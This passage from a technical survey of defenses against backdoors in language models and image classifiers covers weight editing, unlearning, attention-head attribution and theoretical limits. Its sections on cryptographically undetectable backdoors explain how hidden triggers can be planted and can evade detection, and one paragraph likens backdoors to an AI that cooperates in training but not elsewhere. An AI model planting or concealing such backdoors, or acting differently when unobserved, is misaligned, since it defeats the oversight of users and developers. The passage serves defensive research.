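### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose a defense based on transfer, which they compare to vaccination. A developer would plant known backdoors during the original training and remove them later, hoping that this also disables any backdoors an attacker has planted. Someone who receives a finished model could also plant new backdoors and then remove them.

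Bouger and colleagues did not test this on backdoors they did not know about. In the closest test, on the larger Gaperon model, removing a lower-case backdoor they had planted weakened two older ones. But they knew the older triggers and could see which removals worked. A real defender would have to plant a range of behaviours and hope that one was close enough to the attacker's, without being able to measure the result. An attacker could respond by choosing a fixed sentence or, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, by designing a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes. The defense would need no description of the trigger, but it would rely on the attacker's backdoor resembling the defender's.

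*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the general idea of using known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. It reports that clean accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original model's. BD-VAX, a 2026 defense, makes backdoored variants of a model, compares their parameters to find suspicious components, and suppresses those components before further fine-tuning. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested BD-VAX against six attacks on each of two models and found that it left average attack success rates of 37.6% and 27.8%. These rates are much lower than the original 99%, but still too high for dependable protection.

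### Attention heads that carry the behaviour

If removing one backdoor disables others, the backdoors may share parts of the model. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for backdoor behavior. They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted that average while the model processed a clean prompt, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer became. Then they switched off the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3% of the total.

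They also summed the average outputs of those 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the model's internal state at one layer. The table shows ASR in per cent, and the last column uses the best layer for each backdoor.

| Model | Backdoor | Original | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news category | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
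| Llama-2-7B | Answers harmful requests | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news category | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers harmful requests | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

The ablation cut ASR by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although Yu and colleagues summarise its effect as a cut of that size. It again lowered ASR least for the fixed refusal. Subtracting the vector lowered ASR more than ablation did in five of the six cases, while vectors built from random heads lowered it by about 10 points at most. This is consistent with a backdoor that depends more on a direction in the model's activations than on a few dedicated heads. The low ASR for Llama's fixed refusal after subtraction is misleading, however, because most of the answers were reworded refusals, as described earlier.

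Attention heads that matter to a backdoor may also serve an ordinary function. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined this in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find the trigger heads, they gave a model text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they made the same kind of replacement without any trigger, using outputs from French or German texts.

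They compared the ten most important heads in each group using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the groups shared three to six of their ten heads. Random choice would give an index below 0.01. The models relied on many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, for which they have no triggers, so the developers' backdoors did not create these heads.

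This counts against treating the backdoor as a cleanly separate function. A network cannot keep the whole backdoor while losing all its normal behaviour if both use the same heads to choose a language. A defender who disables those heads also risks damaging ordinary German or French. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, the two larger models hardly changed. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to extra routes for French, which makes up a large part of Gaperon's training data.

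The overlap is only partial, and a later paper, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), found that it depends on the stage of processing. The paper traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token's position. In much of the middle of the model, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English classify that position as English, even though disrupting it stops the backdoor. The final MLP then turns the signal into French words, as it does for ordinary French text. The backdoor therefore seems to recognise the trigger and carry the signal in its own way, but it shares the machinery for producing French. A defender could in principle target the separate part, but disrupting the last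 position sometimes turned the output into nonsense as well as stopping the trigger.

Pruning the parts of a model that respond most reliably to a trigger may not remove the behaviour either. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of the two smaller Gaperon models into thousands of simpler features. In one middle layer of the larger of these models, features in the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream (the running total of all components' outputs) identified the French trigger almost perfectly. Activating the attention or MLP features on clean texts made the model write French at most 2% of the time, compared with 89% for a residual-stream feature. In one run, switching off selected residual-stream features cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%.

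Their results also suggest why removing Gaperon's French backdoor disables the German one. In the larger model, the two triggers shared at least one such detecting feature in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. In the smaller model, they shared none in 10 layers. Lasnier and colleagues likewise found that the two triggers shared three of their ten most important heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

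### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, which removes a direction from the model's weights without any training. The defender needs access to the weights and must know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, but doesn't need poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. At each layer, the defender computes a backdoor direction b from the mean difference between triggered and ordinary prompts, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers.

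Kim and colleagues found that simply removing b also weakens a language model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions that control refusal. They therefore collect four refusal directions in a matrix R and change each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream in the edited layers:

W_new = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²,  with u = (I − RRᵀ) b.

Here u is the part of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. The new matrix has no output along b because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and its output along the refusal directions stays the same because Rᵀu = 0. The method edits the layers in order and makes a small correction at each one, because changes in early layers alter what later layers receive.

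Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger for each of three behaviours: writing "You are stupid!", refusing every request, and inserting a secret key into computer code. Their method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, and the models lost less than 1% of their capability on average. In an ablation on one Gemma attack, removing b without protecting refusal raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 points, while the full method raised it by 5.8 points.

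Overwrite fine-tuning makes the same assumption about the trigger. It trains the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted and the normal answers kept, much as Bouger and colleagues do. Its average ASR was far higher, at 29.4% and 29.6%, but all of NEEDLE's advantage came from one behaviour:

| Behaviour | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwriting | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
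| Insult | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 3.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Code insertion | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |

The comparison on code was uneven because the backdoor responds only to requests for code, and Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's backdoor direction but general instructions for overwriting. Overwriting might have done much better with coding prompts. On the refusal backdoor, overwriting beat NEEDLE on average but raised the share of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. NEEDLE is least effective on that backdoor because it is designed to preserve refusal, and the backdoor's output is itself a refusal.

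Bouger and colleagues found that a model that learned to ignore one trigger often ignored a different one too. The failure on code limits what one can conclude from this, because models that had learned to ignore a trigger in general instructions still responded to it in coding requests. How far a removal generalises therefore depends on the kinds of text in the removal data as well as on the triggers.

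### When unlearning moves the backdoor

Some defenses, such as anti-backdoor learning, remove a backdoor by gradient ascent on the loss for triggered examples labeled with the attacker's target class. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain why this can move a text classifier's backdoor to another class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class k is p_k, the probability of that class, except for the target class, where it is p_k − 1. Ascent therefore lowers the target's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability.

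Suppose a trigger in a business article makes a news classifier answer "sports", with probabilities of 0.90 for sports, 0.07 for world news, 0.02 for business and 0.01 for science. Ascent pushes up the score for world news three and a half times as strongly as the score for business. The classifier may then label triggered articles "world news", in which case its ASR for "sports" would be zero even though the trigger still controlled the answer.

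Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For a clean text x and a copy x′ with the trigger, they minimise the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + [ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x)) ] + 0.1·[ 1 − cos(h(x), h(x′)) ] + 0.05·‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second makes the output probabilities match, the third does the same for the internal features h, and the last keeps the weights θ close to their starting values θ₀. No term depends on the attacker's target class, so the defender does not need to know it for this step.

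The defender needs the trigger, or a good estimate of it. Chapagain and colleagues estimate it from the poisoned training set with an existing tool that groups texts by their internal features and treats small, tight groups as poisoned. They then look for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those groups. This method assumes that poisoned texts form separate groups, which Qi and colleagues had deliberately violated with their adaptive attacks on images. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how often the detection step fails.

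They tested five models on three datasets with three attacks. Their main measure adds the trigger to every test text, including those in the target class, and compares the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data. This reveals whether the backdoor has moved to another class, which the attack success rate (ASR) alone would not show. In 30 of the 45 settings, their method came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best competing method did. With a syntactic trigger on film reviews, Llama-2's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative. With the same kind of trigger on news articles, Mistral's accuracy still differed by 31.7 points, and it classified 69% of triggered articles from other classes as the target class.

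Rewriting a sentence to fit an unusual structure can make even a clean model misclassify it, so a high flip rate does not always mean that the backdoor survived. On hate-speech data, BERT classified 47.6% of rewritten texts from the other class as the target class, but its accuracy on rewritten texts was 74.7%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.8%.

All of these tests used classifiers. The loss does not require a fixed list of classes, so a defender could compare next-token probabilities in the same way, but Chapagain and colleagues leave text generation for future work.

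### Why other triggers may still work

The transfer that Bouger and colleagues found is compatible with the image studies in which repaired networks still responded to alternative triggers, because a removal can disable every trigger on a list and still leave some unlisted input that works. Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor and then tried seven other triggers that they had fixed in advance. The image researchers removed one trigger and then searched the repaired network for any input change that would produce the target class.

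The searches also had an advantage over a list of triggers because they could adjust every pixel slightly, and such searches often succeed even on clean networks. The repairs differed too, since Bouger and colleagues trained with the real trigger and the correct continuation. In the image experiments by Min and colleagues, repair with the real trigger and correct labels also best prevented a network from relearning its backdoor.

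Both results could therefore hold for the same model. To find out, someone would have to search the repaired language models for new word sequences that bring back the French or the capital letters, and run the same search on clean models.

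## What theory says about defenses without assumptions

Guaranteeing that a defense works regardless of trigger type requires a proof, and several theoretical results limit what such a proof could establish. These results concern different tasks, such as finding poisoned training examples, deciding whether a network has a backdoor, recognising a triggered input and removing a backdoor. A limit on one task does not necessarily apply to another.

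### A trigger as one more feature

A classifier learns to use any feature of an image that helps predict its label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is one more such feature, and that a defender cannot distinguish it from the others using the data alone, without making an assumption. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the trained network's prediction towards "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so a defender has no clear reason to remove these pictures.

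In their other example, nobody alters the data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary network choose that class. An attacker can exploit the ball like a planted trigger. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends on whether someone intended it, and the images and labels don't record that. The natural backdoors that Xie and colleagues found in clean networks raise the same problem.

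These examples don't mean that real triggers are hard to find. They mean that a defender has to say what sets a trigger apart. Khaddaj and colleagues list four assumptions that existing defenses make, often without stating them:

- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues violate this.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. The hat violates this.
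- Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate this.
- The ordinary data contains enough common features to train an accurate network. A defender can then train many networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the outcome. But accurate networks also need rare features, so in practice this protects against only a small number of poisoned examples.

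Only the second assumption describes the trigger. A defense can therefore be trigger-agnostic in design and still depend on any of the other three.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the average output of a network on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The average is over many random training sets, none of which includes the example being tested. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature at k is

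s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For instance, if the average margin on triggered images is 2.0 with 100 triggered training images and 2.1 with 101, the trigger's strength at 100 is 0.1. The assumption is that the trigger's strength exceeds that of any other feature equally common in the data by some fixed amount.

This assumption has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success. Networks trained without poisoned examples rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, and networks trained on all the poisoned examples usually do, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature made g rise more steeply, that feature would be a better trigger.

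However, g may not be steep at the point where the defender measures it. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated feature strength on CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 networks for each attack, each on a random half of the data. In one of eight settings, with 5% of the data poisoned, each half already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. They found the cause by looking at the poisoned examples, which a defender could not identify.

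The modified method removed the 10% of training examples with the highest scores (20% in the problem setting). After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one point of accuracy on clean images in all eight settings. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attack. In their model, a training set contains N independent examples. If the set is clean, every example comes from a distribution P₀. If an attacker has poisoned it, each example comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector must determine whether the set is poisoned. Both cases are equally likely, so guessing is wrong half the time.

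They compare four types of detector:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained network and some clean examples |
| 1 | The training set and some clean examples |
| 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The training set, P₀ and the exact backdoor distribution P_b |

A defender who extracts a backdoor from a finished network has Type 0 information. Each later type has at least as much information as the one before, so anything impossible for Type 2 is also impossible for Types 0 and 1.

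If P₀ and P_b were almost identical, no detector could succeed. Pichler and colleagues therefore require their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, to be at least 1 − β. A distance of 1 means that the distributions do not overlap, so a small β makes the detector's task easier. Let |X| be the size of the "alphabet", the set of all possible examples. For a Type 2 detector to keep its error at or below α for every allowed pair of distributions, the training set must satisfy

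N ≥ ½·log 2α + √( ¼·(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/2α) ).

Suppose the alphabet has one million members, β is 0.1 and the permitted error α is 0.05. Then log 2α is −2.303, and the first term is −1.15. The terms under the root, 1.33 and 99,999 × 2.303, add up to about 230,258, which has a square root of 479.9. Adding the first term to this root gives just under 479, so the detector needs at least 479 training examples.

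Repeated examples help explain the formula. Suppose clean data is spread evenly over the million possibilities, and the attacker secretly picks 100,000 of them at random and draws every training example from those. Each example looks normal by itself, so the only clue is that examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data. With 100,000 possibilities, a repeat becomes more likely than not only after about 370 draws. A Type 3 detector, which knows the attacker's list, could reach 5% error from a single example.

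The figure of 479 is a minimum and does not guarantee success. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible once N is large enough, but for these values their guarantee requires about 11 trillion examples, even if all the data is poisoned.

For images, even the minimum training set is far too large to collect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the alphabet, or set of possible images, has size 256³⁰⁷², about 10⁷³⁹⁸. With β at 0.001 and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. If the alphabet is infinite, no finite training set is enough, and the error is one half. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar bound for detectors that judge single inputs, such as BaDExpert.

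This worst-case result means that every detector fails for some combination of clean distribution and attack, but these need not resemble photographs and stickers. In the example above, the attacker's list has no pattern, so a network could hardly learn it as a trigger except by memorising it. Real images are highly structured, and an attacker needs a trigger she can apply to new inputs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios. They also prove that if the possible distributions are restricted enough for a detector to learn to recognise unfamiliar data, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows the attack.

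The theorem also applies only to detection. A defender who treats every network as suspect may be able to remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one.

### Undetectable backdoors

The no-free-lunch theorem limits what a detector can learn from its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives another limit, based on the detector's computing time. In the paper's definition, the attacker has one algorithm that trains a network and returns it with a secret key, and another that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the network's answer flips. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. It is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two using queries alone.

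Their black-box construction works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But someone who inspects the weights might recognise the signature check.

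Their main white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i · cos( 2π(g_i·x + b_i) ) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i from a normal distribution and the offsets b_i at random, then trains only the output weights w_i. The attacker uses the same algorithm and training data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks the same and has a hidden regularity. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the sum and the answer. Distinguishing the two distributions is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

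If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient extraction procedure can reveal it by producing experts that an efficient test can tell apart from those of clean networks. Suppose the test calls an expert suspicious with probability p₁ if the network was backdoored and p₀ if it was clean. If p₁ and p₀ differed noticeably, running the extraction and then the test would distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, which white-box undetectability rules out. The same argument applies to trigger inversion and to any pruning score.

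It does not rule out an expert that responds to the key unnoticed. It also does not rule out an input filter, because the detector in the definition never sees a triggered input. But suppose a defender using a filter like BaDExpert kept the random features fixed, as this training method does, and retrained only the output weights. The key reverses every cosine whatever the output weights are, so the suspect network, the expert and the helper would all reverse their answers together.

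Suppose the suspect network labels a clean input +1, and the helper gives that label a confidence of 0.9 and the expert 0.3. With the key added, the suspect network outputs −1, and the helper and expert give −1 the same confidences they gave +1. The triggered input therefore gets almost the same score as the clean one, and the filter does no better than chance. Extraction itself also fails, because the expert outputs the attacker's label for a triggered input only if it labels the clean version correctly, so ASR falls as fast as CA. Retraining the hidden layer too might break the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well it survives further training.

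### How far the constructions reach

The white-box constructions of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer whose random weights come from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained network follow no such distribution, so there is no obvious standard for what a clean network looks like. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether the construction works as described and notes that parts of it are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

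*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies another weakness in the random-feature construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes stronger than the attacker's, so the key, though undetectable, gives its holder no more power than an ordinary adversarial attack would.

Their own construction extends the idea to deep networks and gives the key-holder an advantage. It requires a frozen first layer of random Gaussian weights that compresses n input values to m, inputs that are bounded whole numbers, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker plants a vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output, even if the two inputs are very different. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find such a pair.

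This backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing time, because the distributions of backdoored and honest networks are close. The distance between them is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is small only if m is much smaller than n, meaning that the first layer compresses its input strongly. An extraction procedure could therefore reveal little about such networks, however long it ran. But the backdoor makes the network treat different inputs as alike, which is not the same as making it assign any chosen input to a target class.

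Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to more general networks and to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour look alike. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical and note that even the networks without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

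### Why ordinary poisoning is different

In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker influences the network only through its training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that such an attack cannot produce the kind of secrecy that a signature provides. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If training on m examples labelled according to V produces a network that responds only to triggered inputs, then the training procedure has learned V, and a defender with m labelled examples of her own can learn it by running the same procedure. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning cannot plant a backdoor with that trigger.

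Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's key was a single secret position in the text, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This does not contradict the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, although that theorem also covers poisoned data. Their detectors are given the clean distribution, or even the attack, but a Type 2 detector is not given labels showing which examples are triggered. Kaneko's defender has representative examples with those labels. A defender might get some labelled examples from red teaming or from investigating an attack, but extraction is meant for defenders who have none. The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key, because those inputs would come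 from a different distribution than the one used to test the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that she cannot detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each answer is wrong with probability 15%, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which questions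 the program gets wrong.

To apply this to backdoors, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the cleaned model to have almost the same distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. The attacker's choice then has almost no effect on the result. One of their methods works on inputs that are strings of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of some of the values, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. They assume that the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero coefficients all have a size of at least τ. The defender then:

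1. Queries the suspect model to find the products whose coefficients are larger than about τ/2.
2. Discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples.
3. Adds up the products with their new coefficients to get the clean model.

Suppose τ is 0.3. The method requires the suspect model's mean squared error to be at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025, which keeps each of its coefficients within 0.1 of the true function's. Coefficients that should be nonzero are then at least 0.2, and those that should be zero are at most 0.1. A cut-off of 0.15 therefore selects the same products for every sufficiently accurate model, and the attacker can't control which products are selected or what their new coefficients are. The guarantee also covers undetectable backdoors, because no step depends on finding a backdoor.

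The method requires uniformly random inputs and an accurate suspect model, whose accuracy the defender can check on random examples. It also requires the true labels to have the right structure, which she may have to assume. Photographs are not uniformly random, and nobody has shown that their labels have this structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give related methods for labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice. They prove that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Without one, querying the suspect model is generally no more useful than having random labelled examples, so cleaning it would take as much work as training a new one.

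The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a removal method that averages the network's answers over random noise added to the input. This works only if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does, so the method still assumes that triggers are small. The newer method avoids this assumption by querying the model at random points across the whole input space instead of near the given input.

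### Defense by learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the task of recognising a triggered input. They define it as a game with two possible answers, 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a class F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
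4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins with probability 1 minus a constant times ε·d, or one half, whichever is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way.

The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender uses the function she received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input she is testing. She repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample is small enough that it usually contains none of the inputs where the attacker changed the output, so the new function usually gives the same output as f on the tested input. If d is 100 and ε is one in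 a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, each sample has only about 200 inputs, and the proof doesn't guarantee that she does better than guessing.

This strategy takes far too long to run in general. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from random examples, that algorithm can replace the slow step, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse does not always hold. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, even if the defender has the triggered input, because an attacker can use obfuscation to hide the changed answer.

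Decision trees have a much faster defense that involves no learning. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. An attacker who may change only a few answers therefore has to put the trigger in a deep leaf, and a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs that deep. The defender flags any input that reaches such a leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computes its answer, and they would like similar defenses for other classes of functions.

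All these positive results require the trigger to be drawn at random from D. If the attacker could choose it, she could swap the roles of the original and the backdoored function, and the defender could not tell which was which. Real attackers choose their triggers, and a photograph with a patch on it is not a random draw from ordinary photographs. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training but not elsewhere. They note that nothing makes the trigger random in that case either, so a defense based on learning might not work there.

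### The assumption that extraction makes instead

Extraction assumes that small weight changes damage the network's response to the trigger less than its normal behaviour. This is similar to assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature, but it measures strength by how well the response survives weight changes instead of by how much one more training example adds to it. The two measures can give different results. In the setting where Khaddaj and colleagues measured almost no strength, extra poisoned examples had no effect because the networks had already learned the trigger well, and a well-learned response might easily survive unlearning.

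Extraction assumes that the backdoor outlasts normal behaviour. This assumption neither implies nor follows from the assumption that the trigger is small. A warp is not a small trigger, but its backdoor outlasted normal behaviour in the tests by Xie and colleagues. A small white square whose target depends on the true class meets the size assumption but makes the extraction assumption less likely to hold. In the random-feature construction, the trigger is small because the key changes only a small share of the input values. Trigger inversion still cannot expose it, and extraction also fails if the hidden layer stays fixed.

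In practice, extraction's assumption seems to be the weaker of the two, because it held for many more kinds of attack. It is also harder for an attacker to violate by poisoning alone. She can easily change a trigger's shape, but in experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues, a backdoor tied to the true class was harder to plant. An attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights may not face that difficulty. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer who outsources training could supply the random numbers herself and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this would not help someone who downloads a finished network.

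Little theory covers when extraction's assumption holds. The linear analysis by Qi and colleagues assumes the separation that extraction needs. The main conditions in the results on removal and learnability concern the data or the class of functions, which the defender may know something about. Extraction's condition instead concerns how the attacker's training shaped the network, and the defender can't check it without the trigger.

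Theory gives more support to BaDExpert's helper than to its expert. The voting strategy of Christiano and colleagues compares a suspect function with copies that are unlikely to have learned the backdoor. The helper plays a role similar to those copies, but no comparable theorem exists for the expert.
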